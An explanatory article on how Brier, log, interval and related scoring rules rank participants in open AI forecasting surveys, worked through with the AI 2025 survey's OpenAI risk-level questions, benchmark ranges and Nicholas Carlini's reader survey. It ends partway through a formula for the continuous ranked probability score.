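# How scoring rules rank participants in open AI forecasting surveys, and what participants get wrong about them

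## What an open AI forecasting survey asks, and how an answer becomes a score

An AI forecasting survey is a questionnaire about measurable near-term events in artificial intelligence, such as the best result on a named test, the revenue of named companies, or the risk rating that a developer gives its own model. Anyone may enter an open survey. Participants answer with probabilities, medians or ranges. Once the outcomes are known, the organisers apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, and they often publish a ranking of all participants. A participant's rank depends on the organisers' choice of formula as well as on the answers and outcomes.

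Binksmith, Dean and Lifland ran one such survey, AI 2025, for AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, and the AI Futures Project, a research group (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Its eleven questions were all optional. Five were about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, and four were about the risk ratings OpenAI publishes for its models. Of the other two, one was about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and one was about the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

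Each question in such a survey needs resolution criteria, which fix in advance how the organisers will rule on the outcome (the resolution). *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that co-runs a yearly contest, gives a simple example: "Will Congress do a good job?" is no use, but a question about whether its approval rating will exceed 40% on a given date is fine. The criteria in AI 2025 were more detailed. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Binksmith and colleagues counted only results from a single attempt per problem, which excluded a 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its model o3 from the best of five attempts. They restricted the revenue question to three companies because nobody outside Google or Microsoft can easily separate AI revenue from the rest. A participant with a sound view of AI progress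 could still lose points by not reading these criteria carefully.

Even careful criteria sometimes fail to settle a question. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion risk, but in April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. The organisers annulled the question, meaning they gave it no answer and left it out of the scores. Eli Lifland made such rulings for AI 2025 and also chose the scoring method. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the announcement of the next edition, he explains that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

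### Surveys, tournaments and panels

AI 2025 was a one-off survey: people forecast within a window of about seven weeks and then waited for the year to end. Tournaments usually let participants update their forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, encouraged updates in a 2025 policy challenge with the research organisation RAND and averaged participants' scores over time, so a forecast that stood for a month counted for more than one that stood for a day. The 2026 contest that Astral Codex Ten announced in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* falls between the two. Metaculus takes a snapshot of all standing forecasts on 17 January, and that snapshot alone decides the contest ranking and the division of $10,000 in prizes. Participants may keep updating all year, but their later forecasts affect only the site's general leaderboards.

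A recruited panel differs from an open survey in who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" in repeated waves since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters by their record. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the others did very well on a public forecasting site. Some of the panel's questions would fit in an open survey. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Other questions concern a time much further ahead. The panel's eighth wave, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their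 AI Timelines*, repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040.

Unlike the organisers of a panel, those of an open survey don't know in advance whose opinions they will measure. AI 2025 recruited mainly through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* profiles the participants. About three quarters reported some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task, at lower cost, by 2030. Participants who ranked high in AI 2025 therefore did so among people with roughly this outlook, and they may not rank as high in a different group.

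### Two formulas for a yes-or-no question

The simplest question to score has two possible outcomes. Write *q* for the probability that a participant reports, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common scoring rules are:

Brier score = (*q* − *x*)²

Log score = ln *q* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast that was certain and wrong, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the participant gave to what happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

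| Reported probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

On a single yes-or-no question, the Brier and log scores rank participants in the same order, because both depend only on the probability each person gave to the actual outcome, but the gaps between participants differ. Raising a forecast from 95% to 99% barely changes either score if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the change adds 0.08 to a Brier score that was already close to its worst value and lowers the log score by another 1.61. The log score has no lower limit, so a participant who reports 0% for something that then happens gets minus infinity. Metaculus prevents this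 by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

Both rules date from the early 1950s, when meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to judge weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade forecasters at the US Weather Bureau. He complained that existing grading systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would get a good grade than to work out the weather. The log score goes back to *Rational Decisions* (1952), which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. In it, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a method for encouraging people to estimate probabilities accurately and connected it with information theory. The standard modern treatment of both rules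 is Gneiting and Raftery (2007), *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*.

Anyone comparing Brier scores from different sources should check the scale first. Brier's original score adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so an 80% forecast of rain also counts as a 20% forecast of no rain. With two outcomes the gaps are equal, which makes his score exactly twice the one above, with a worst value of 2. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses the version that runs from 0 to 1. Some writers also flip the sign so that higher is better. An 80% forecast of an event that happens can therefore score 0.04, 0.08 in Brier's original, −0.08 in the 2005 report version of Gneiting and Raftery's review, or −0.04 in MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). The choice of version doesn't affect a ranking if the organisers use the same one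 throughout, but it can badly mislead a participant who compares a score of 0.20 from one survey with a score of 0.20 from another.

### Why the honest answer has the best expected score

Scoring rules use squares and logarithms because a simpler rule can reward participants for reporting probabilities they don't believe. If the score were just the probability that the participant gave to the right answer, an 80% forecast would earn 0.8 if it came true and 0.2 if it did not. Metaculus illustrates the problem with the probability of rolling a six with a fair die, which is about 17%. A participant who reports that figure would average 0.72 under this rule, while one who reports 5% would average 0.80.

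A line of algebra shows that this is no quirk of dice. Suppose that a participant believes the event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The expected score under the obvious rule is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)

This is a straight line in *q*. If *p* is above one half, the line slopes upward and the best report is 100%, and if *p* is below one half, the best report is 0%. Every report does equally well when *p* is exactly one half. Otherwise, a participant who understands the rule will report only 0% or 100%, so the organisers will learn only which side of 50% each person is on.

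A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery write this condition as S(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ S(*P*, *Q*), where *Q* is the forecaster's true belief, *P* is any other forecast, and S is the expected score, with higher being better. The rule is strictly proper if only the true belief gives the best expected score. Participants may also have in mind a scheme that counts how many questions they "got right", giving one point whenever the outcome they rated more likely happens. This scheme is proper, because reporting a true belief never lowers the expected score. But it is not strictly proper, because a person who believes 80% expects the same number of points from reporting 51%, 80% or 100%.

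For the Brier score, the expected value with belief *p* and report *q* is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Expanding both sides confirms that they are equal. The first term on the right comes from the event's own uncertainty and does not involve *q*, so the participant cannot change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. Reporting a probability ten percentage points above or below one's belief adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, whatever that belief is.

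For the log score, the expected value is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is (*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which is positive while *q* is below *p* and negative once *q* is above it, so the peak lies at *q* = *p*. Subtracting the expected score of the report from that of the honest answer gives the loss:

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard information-theory measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike the Brier loss, it depends on where on the probability scale the error falls. MacKay shows that for small errors of a given size, it is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is large near 0% and 100%. A participant who believes 50% and reports 51% loses about 0.0002 in expectation, while one who believes 98% and reports 99% loses about 0.004, roughly twenty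 times as much. The Brier loss is 0.0001 in both cases.

A participant who believes an event has an 80% chance might wonder whether to report a higher probability. The next table gives the expected result of four possible reports.

| Report, with a true belief of 80% | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected score under the "obvious" rule (higher is better) |
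|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.20 | minus infinity | 0.80 |

Under both proper rules 80% is the best report. Only the improper rule favours 100%.

A participant who believes 80% but reports 100% can expect a worse score than an honest rival with the same belief, despite beating that rival four times out of five. Those four times, the scores are 0 and 0.04, where lower is better. The fifth time they are 1 and 0.64, a loss nine times the size of each win. People might believe that exaggerating helps because, when a question resolves as expected, a bolder answer would have scored better. But participants have to choose before they know the outcome. Metaculus makes the same point with its Baseline score, a rescaled log score on which a 50% forecast gets 0 and higher is better. A person who believes 80% can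 expect +28 from reporting 80%, +21 from 90% and −34 from 99%.

Participants who give answers more extreme than their beliefs worsen their expected score on a single question, though someone who cares only about finishing first has a different aim. Mild exaggeration does little harm. Under the Brier score, a participant who believes an event is 80% likely but answers 90% raises their expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.17, a difference too small to detect in the results of one question or even a dozen.

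### From one question to a total

Organisers add or average the scores from separate questions, sometimes after multiplying each by a question weight. Honest reporting on each question still gives the best expected total, because that total is the sum of the expected scores, as long as the weights do not depend on the answers. Over a hundred independent questions like the one above, the honest participant can expect a Brier total of 16 and the one who always reports 100% a total of 20. A reward out of proportion to the score can remove the incentive to report honestly, as in MacKay's example of a weather forecaster whose bonus depends on passing a threshold.

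When questions are optional, adding up scores rewards skipping, because a skipped question adds 0, which is a perfect score under both rules. Averaging over the questions each person answered fixes this, but the average still depends on which questions they chose. If an event has probability *p*, an honest and well-informed forecaster expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and less than 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. Someone who answers only the easy questions can therefore expect a better average than an equally good forecaster who answers them all. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Open surveys with optional questions do not meet this condition unless the organisers make some adjustment.

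A total also doesn't show what kind of mistake a forecaster makes, such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance occur. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts by grouping those with similar probabilities and counting how often it rained in each group. When the stated probability was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is reasonable. When it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecaster could have improved by lowering the high probabilities, without knowing anything more about the weather. The proof that honesty is best does not help here, because it takes the forecaster's belief as given, and in this case the belief itself was off.

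Good calibration alone does not earn a good score. The average Brier score splits into three parts, which MacKay derives for forecasts sorted into groups:

average Brier score = *f*(1 − *f*) − separation + miscalibration

Here *f* is the overall share of events that happened. Separation is the average squared distance between *f* and the share that happened in each group. It is large when the forecaster puts events that happen and events that don't into different groups. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and the share that happened. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have had perfect calibration but no separation, and would have scored 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. The actual forecasts, which varied with the occasion, scored about 0.095.

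These checks need a lot of answers. Splitting 85 forecasts into five groups leaves an average of 17 per group, and the share of predicted events that happened in a group that size can easily be ten percentage points off by chance. AI 2025 had four yes-or-no questions, and the organisers annulled one. The remaining three are enough to score and rank a participant, but not to show whether the participant is well calibrated.

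## Three yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's risk levels, scored two ways

The yes-or-no questions in AI 2025 were about OpenAI's preparedness scorecard, on which the company rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas of risk. Binksmith and colleagues asked whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, an AI system with a "pre-mitigation" score at or above a given level. A pre-mitigation score is the rating before OpenAI adds safeguards. The four areas included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk (CBRN) and model autonomy, which covered abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown.

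Epoch AI published the median forecasts and the final rulings, and the scores in the last two columns follow from them.

| Risk area | Rise needed for a Yes | Median forecast | Ruling | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| CBRN | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 | −0.43 |
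| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Annulled | none | none |

The median forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.2575 and a mean log score of about −0.715. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored slightly better on both, with 0.25 and −0.693.

This is possible even though the medians were on the right side of 50% for two of the three questions, because neither scoring rule counts right answers. Epoch AI writes that the median forecaster "correctly surmised" the rises in cybersecurity and model autonomy, and underestimated CBRN. That describes the direction accurately, but it is easy to misread as two right answers and one wrong one. Compared with answering 50%, the forecasts of 60% and 65% improved the total Brier score by about 0.22, and the 30% on CBRN worsened it by 0.24. A CBRN median of 33% would have put the medians ahead under both rules.

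One phrase in an analyst's article is weak evidence that participants misread their own scores this way, but it does show how naturally people summarise a short list of forecasts by counting the correct ones.

These results also don't show that the median forecaster knew less than someone who answers 50% to every question. If the three medians were exactly the right probabilities and the events were independent, all three events would happen about 12% of the time, and the medians would still score worse than 50% answers about 40% of the time under either rule. Their expected advantage in mean Brier score would be only 0.024, which is too small to detect with three questions.

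### The same answers in a different order

Both rules lead to the same conclusion about the medians, but they can rank individual participants differently on these same three questions. In an invented example, Forecaster A says 97% for cybersecurity, 5% for CBRN and 97% for model autonomy, while Forecaster B says 45% for all three.

| | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | A's log score | B's log score |
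|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.0009 | 0.3025 | −0.03 | −0.80 |
| CBRN | 0.9025 | 0.3025 | −3.00 | −0.80 |
| Model autonomy | 0.0009 | 0.3025 | −0.03 | −0.80 |
| Mean | 0.301 | 0.3025 | −1.02 | −0.80 |

A wins narrowly on the Brier score, where lower is better. B wins clearly on the log score, where higher is better, despite being on the wrong side of 50% on all three questions.

The two scores rank A and B differently because of the CBRN question. Under the Brier score, A gains about 0.30 on B for each of the cybersecurity and model autonomy questions, just enough to offset the 0.60 it loses on CBRN. Under the log score, A gains 0.77 on each of those two questions but loses 2.20 on CBRN. The log penalty for a confident wrong answer has no upper limit, unlike the Brier penalty.

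*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that if the events are independent, multiplying the probabilities a participant gave to what happened produces the probability they assigned to the whole set of outcomes. The logarithm turns this product into a sum without changing anyone's rank, so a log total, unlike a Brier total, represents this joint probability. A gave the three Yes rulings a joint probability of 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.97, or 4.7%. The figure was 9.1% for B, 11.7% for the medians, and 12.5% for a row of 50% answers.

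Both rules are strictly proper, so each gives a perfect forecaster the best expected score. But when none of the competing forecasters is perfect, as in every real survey, the two rules can rank them differently, as Du (2020) notes in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The example above depends on its exact numbers, and B would have won under both rules if A had said 4% for CBRN instead of 5%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) cites a comparison in which the log score and two quadratic rules gave similar rankings to two sets of UK inflation forecasts, one from the Monetary Policy Committee and one from a survey of outside forecasters. Forecasters who try to score well under one particular rule may be more likely to change places when the rule changes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers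 trained copies of a language model with different scoring rules as the reward and tested them on 965 new questions. The copies trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the score they were trained on.

### Which rule suits which survey

According to *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, there is no agreed criterion for choosing between proper scoring rules. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends choosing the style of penalty to fit the task. That seems right, but organisers then have to decide what their survey is for.

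There is a good case for using the log score when questions are about unlikely dangers. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.9801 and one who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, so the Brier score barely separates them. Their log scores are much further apart, at −4.6 and −9.2. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to prepare for the event.

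Du also argues that the log score translates directly into bits of information and that it is the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Locality matters when a question has more than two possible outcomes, because the Brier score then also depends on how a participant spread the remaining probability over the other outcomes. A yes-or-no question has only one other outcome, so locality is no reason to prefer the log score for the questions about OpenAI's risk levels.

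The Brier score is attractive mainly because no single answer can ruin a participant's total. An answer of 0.1% to a question that resolves Yes is penalised as much as four answers of 50% under the Brier score and as much as ten under the log score. In a survey with three scored questions, one such answer would decide a participant's place under the log score, whatever they answered on the other two. Such an answer might reflect serious overconfidence, but it might also come from a typing error or a disputed ruling. Prophet Arena, a benchmark for forecasts by language models described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), uses the Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports both rules, because AI agents can be nearly certain of success on tasks they then fail, and the log score penalises this sharply.

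Organisers who want the log score without its infinite penalty usually add a cap. The safer way is to limit the probabilities participants can report, as Metaculus does. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* sets the limit at one in a million away from certainty, which makes the worst possible score about −13.8. Participants who are surer than that can go no further than the limit, but everyone else still does best by reporting honestly.

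The other way is to accept any answer but put a floor under the score. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, analyzes a floor that treats any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as if it were 0.1%. If a participant is 99.95% sure of a Yes and the answer is No, they get the same score whether they reported 99.95% or 100%. If the answer is Yes, 100% scores slightly better. Rounding up is therefore the better strategy, so the floored log score is no longer strictly proper. Anyone more than about 99.7% sure does better on average by reporting 100%, but the gain is at most about 0.001 per question. The Brier score needs no floor, so it doesn't have this problem.

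None of these caps would affect A or B, since A's boldest wrong answer was 5%. For A to tie with B on the log score, organisers would have to limit every answer to between about 12% and 88%, and few participants would accept that as a fair record of their forecasts.

### How the CBRN question came to resolve Yes

OpenAI settled two of the questions within weeks of the survey's close. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, a safety report on a reasoning model, rated the model Medium on model autonomy, making it the first to reach that level, but still Low on cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, dated 25 February 2025, rated a web-browsing model Medium on cybersecurity. CBRN and persuasion were still at Medium, one level below what a Yes required.

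OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, then changed the scorecard. It replaced CBRN with a narrower category for biological and chemical capabilities, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics. It also kept only two thresholds, High and Critical, and removed persuasion from the framework. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN and persuasion questions would both resolve as ambiguous. They said the CBRN question was ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it tracked that risk, and added that OpenAI's newest models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in the new category anyway.

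Two months later, in July, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT agent*, its safety report on a model that can browse, run code and use other applications, that it would treat the model as High in the biological and chemical domain. OpenAI described this as a precaution and wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5* report contains the same wording about gpt-5-thinking.

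The organisers eventually ruled the CBRN question Yes and left the persuasion question annulled. Epoch AI does not explain the reversal and refers readers to the survey's site for the reasoning behind the rulings. It says that a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met the original framework's standard for High. A model could meet that standard either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving anyone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a CBRN threat. Many forecasters had argued that truly novel threats were a long way off, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but they had not expected models to help novices in this way.

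OpenAI's July decision is probably the main basis for the Yes, since it was the first High rating and came after the organisers had predicted an ambiguous result. The ruling is reasonable because a biological threat is a CBRN threat, and the question was about what OpenAI would report, not what its models could do. But a stricter judge could have objected that the original category no longer existed, or that treating a model as High as a precaution is different from reporting that it scored High. Metaculus hosted copies of the questions, and its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* page at one point showed a forecast of only 40% for CBRN when cybersecurity and model autonomy had already resolved Yes.

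The ruling on the CBRN question affects the scores more than the choice between Brier and log scoring does. The next table gives mean Brier scores and, after the slash, mean log scores for the same answers under three possible rulings.

| Answers (cybersecurity, CBRN, autonomy) | CBRN ruled Yes | CBRN annulled | CBRN ruled No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians: 60%, 30%, 65% | 0.258 / −0.72 | 0.141 / −0.47 | 0.124 / −0.43 |
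| Forecaster A: 97%, 5%, 97% | 0.301 / −1.02 | 0.001 / −0.03 | 0.001 / −0.04 |
| Forecaster B: 45%, 45%, 45% | 0.303 / −0.80 | 0.303 / −0.80 | 0.269 / −0.73 |
| 50% throughout | 0.250 / −0.69 | 0.250 / −0.69 | 0.250 / −0.69 |

If the organisers had kept to their May expectation, the medians would have comfortably beaten the row of 50% answers, and A would have looked like an almost perfect forecaster under both rules. Annulling a question removes it from everyone's total, which helps participants who were about to score badly on it and hurts those who were about to score well.

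The handling of the persuasion question also affected the scores. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion before any model reached High, so the question of whether it would report a High rating, read literally, resolved No. The organisers' decision to annul the question is easy to defend, because participants had not been forecasting whether OpenAI would keep the category. But a No would have given the median forecast of 40% a Brier score of 0.16. That would have lowered the median forecasts' average score over four questions to 0.233, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout.

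Participants in such a survey are in effect forecasting the organisers' ruling, which can contradict the facts or a fair reading of the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) works out the effect on the log score in a simplified case, where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and a fixed share of rulings is wrong. If that share is 5%, a forecaster who knows every true probability improves their expected score by raising any answer below 9% to 9% and lowering any answer above 91% to 91%. The average gain is small, about 0.005 per question. The adjustment is honest, because someone who is 99% sure of an event but expects 5% of rulings to be wrong should be only about 94% sure of a Yes ruling.

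Makers of forecasting bots seem to have learned something similar from experience. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's bot tournaments and related research, reports that keeping forecasts between a set minimum and maximum was the practice most strongly correlated with better performance (0.48) among the winning bots in autumn 2025. We can't tell from the correlation whether the limits protected those bots from doubtful rulings or from their own overconfidence.

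## Ranges instead of probabilities: Carlini's reader survey and the AI 2025 intervals

The other seven questions in AI 2025 were about quantities, such as a benchmark score or a sum of money. Participants gave a median, the value they thought the outcome was as likely to be above as below, and could add an 80% range. A range can be in the wrong place or have the wrong width, and a scoring rule has to account for both errors.

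Five days before AI 2025 opened, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini put about 30 similar questions to the readers of his website in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Half were yes-or-no questions. For the other half, readers chose a low and a high value so that they were 90% sure the answer would lie between them. They could answer as many questions as they liked, and Carlini offered to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 to tell them how their predictions were holding up.

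In a follow-up in early 2025, long before any of those emails was due, he reported that on one question no value could fall inside more than half of the readers' 90% ranges. He then argued in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that people should have wide margins of error about language models. He thought the models might surpass human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or might only become somewhat better and cheaper.

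### What one divided question shows

At least half of the ranges on Carlini's divided question will miss the answer, whatever it is. Two ranges that don't overlap cannot both have a 90% chance of containing the answer, because the chances would add up to 180%. For the same reason, nobody could consistently believe that the readers' ranges had an average chance above 50% of containing it. So we can already say that the ranges on this question were too narrow as a group.

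The implications for the readers' calibration are less clear, because calibration depends on many questions. People with different information can each be right nine times out of ten and still sometimes disagree badly. But if everyone's ranges miss 10% of the time, at least half of the ranges can miss on no more than 20% of the questions, since half of the ranges missing on 20% of the questions already accounts for the full 10%. With about fifteen range questions, the limit is about three. One divided question is within this limit, but six or seven would be hard to explain without overconfidence.

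Still, readers of the same website who forecast publicly reported facts probably don't have very different information, so overconfidence seems the most likely explanation even for the one question. Some readers may instead have misunderstood the question or its unit, which would also split the answers into separate groups. Neither explanation shows whether any particular reader was overconfident.

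An individual reader could easily misread their own results too. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 90% ranges for fifteen independent questions misses 1.5 on average, with about a 21% chance of missing none and a 6% chance of missing four or more. A single miss is therefore no sign of overconfidence. Catching every answer is not the goal, because a person who never misses over a hundred questions is giving ranges that are too wide.

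A panel can also do well as a group while many of its members, judged by their own ranges, do badly. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* treats the 352 AI experts whom the researcher Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 as one forecaster, and praises them for being wrong only once with their 90% ranges (they expected AI to have beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds).

### Why 906 ranges are not 906 tests

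The ranges in AI 2025 can be compared with actual outcomes. For each question, Epoch AI published the coverage rate, which is the share of stated ranges that contained the true value.

| Question | Valid 80% ranges | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 130 | 70.0% |
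| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 132 | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 111 | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 111 | 73.0% |

In total, 702 of the 906 ranges, or about 77%, contained the outcome. If these were 906 independent tests, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points, and the shortfall from 80% would look like fairly good evidence of slight overconfidence.

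But there were only seven outcomes. All 111 revenue ranges were scored against the same figure, $30.4 billion, and 47 missed it. If revenue had been $20 billion, many of those 47 would probably have been hits, even though the forecasts were no better. If each of the 111 ranges had independently had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, the coverage rate would rarely have been more than about eight points away from 80%, but it was 22 points below.

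A more cautious calculation treats each question as one observation. The seven coverage rates average 76.7%, with a standard error of about 4 points, so a rough 95% interval for the participants' long-run coverage runs from 67% to 87%. That is consistent with perfect calibration, clear overconfidence or mild underconfidence. By this calculation, the 906 ranges provide about as much information as a hundred independent ones. Even that is probably an overestimate, because Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks tend to move together. A year of unexpectedly fast progress would have pushed all five outcomes towards the top of people's ranges.

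A correction to one question's outcome can change whether many ranges count as hits. Epoch AI changed the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. A range that includes 66.3% but ends below 72.6% is a hit under the first figure and a miss under the second. Epoch AI doesn't specify which figure the 85.8% coverage rate refers to.

Only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question also gave a valid range, and they may well have been more comfortable with probabilities than the rest. So the AI 2025 results don't contradict Carlini's finding, since they come from different people and use a different confidence level. They show no sign of overconfidence as large as that on his one divided question.

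### A score for ranges

Coverage is a useful check on calibration, but it is not a proper score. If a survey asked for 90% ranges and ranked people by how close their coverage came to 90%, a participant with ten questions could give nine enormous ranges, such as revenue between zero and a trillion dollars, and one range so narrow that it is bound to miss. Their coverage would be exactly 90%, and nobody would have learned anything from their answers. Ranking people by the number of hits would be worse, since everyone should then give enormous ranges.

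The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 review also covers, fixes this by charging for width as well as for misses:

Interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the range to the outcome, if it falls outside)

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the range, and *α* is the probability left outside it. For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 10 to the score. For a 90% range, each unit adds 20. Lower scores are better. The next table applies the formula to four invented 80% ranges for the revenue question, in billions of dollars.

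| 80% range | Width | Penalty for missing $30.4 billion | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 22 | 10 | 84 | 94 |
| 8 to 40 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 12 to 30 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| 25 to 35 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The range from 12 to 30 scores better than the range from 8 to 40, even though only the wider range contains the true value. A participant who only counts hits will find this confusing. The narrow miss adds 4 points to the penalty, while the wider range's extra width adds 14.

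To see why the score is proper, suppose a participant is deciding whether to raise the upper end of an 80% range by $1 billion. Raising it always adds 1 to the width, but takes up to 10 off the penalty if the outcome is above the range. It is therefore worth raising as long as the participant thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the outcome is above it. The best upper end is the value they think the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. By the same argument, the best lower end is the value they think it has a 10% chance of falling below.

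The best answer therefore leaves a 10% chance on each side of the range. Carlini's instructions required only that readers be 90% sure the answer fell within their range, so a reader could leave a 2% chance below it and an 8% chance above it. Under the interval score for 90% ranges, that reader could expect a better score by moving both ends up until each side had 5%.

Misjudging the width makes the expected score moderately worse. Suppose a participant's belief follows a bell curve and the question asks for an 80% range. If they give a range they are only 50% sure of, their expected score is about 23% worse than the best available. If they give a range they are 95% sure of, it is about 17% worse. Neither difference would be easy to notice over seven questions.

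### Medians and whole distributions

When a participant gives only a median, the organisers can score only its distance from the outcome. They usually use the absolute error, which ignores whether the forecast was too high or too low. The median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, and its absolute error was $14.4 billion. This score rewards participants for reporting their true median, because raising an answer slightly helps if the outcome is higher and hurts equally if it is lower, and at the median the two are equally likely. Squared error would instead reward them for reporting their mean, which for revenue would be above the median for most people because a few very high outcomes are possible.

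Absolute error gives no credit for knowing how uncertain one is. Two people who answer $16 billion get the same score, even if one would have bet heavily on a figure between 15 and 17 and the other thought 40 quite possible. A weighted interval score combines both parts of the answer. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for COVID-19 forecasts, which research teams submitted as a median and eleven ranges. With their weights, a median and a single 80% range score

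(0.5 × absolute error + 0.1 × interval score) / 1.5

A median of 16 with a range from 12 to 22 scores 11.1, and the same median with a range from 8 to 40 scores 6.9. The method works for people's judgements as well as computer models, and *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* used it for people's judgements.

Some surveys collect a whole probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score then extends the Brier score to quantities. Imagine splitting the revenue question into a long series of yes-or-no questions: will revenue be at most $10 billion, at most $11 billion, and so on, with ever finer steps. The distribution implies a probability for each. The continuous ranked probability score, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out, is the Brier score added up over all these thresholds. An equivalent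 formula is easier to calculate:

Continuous ranked probability score = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

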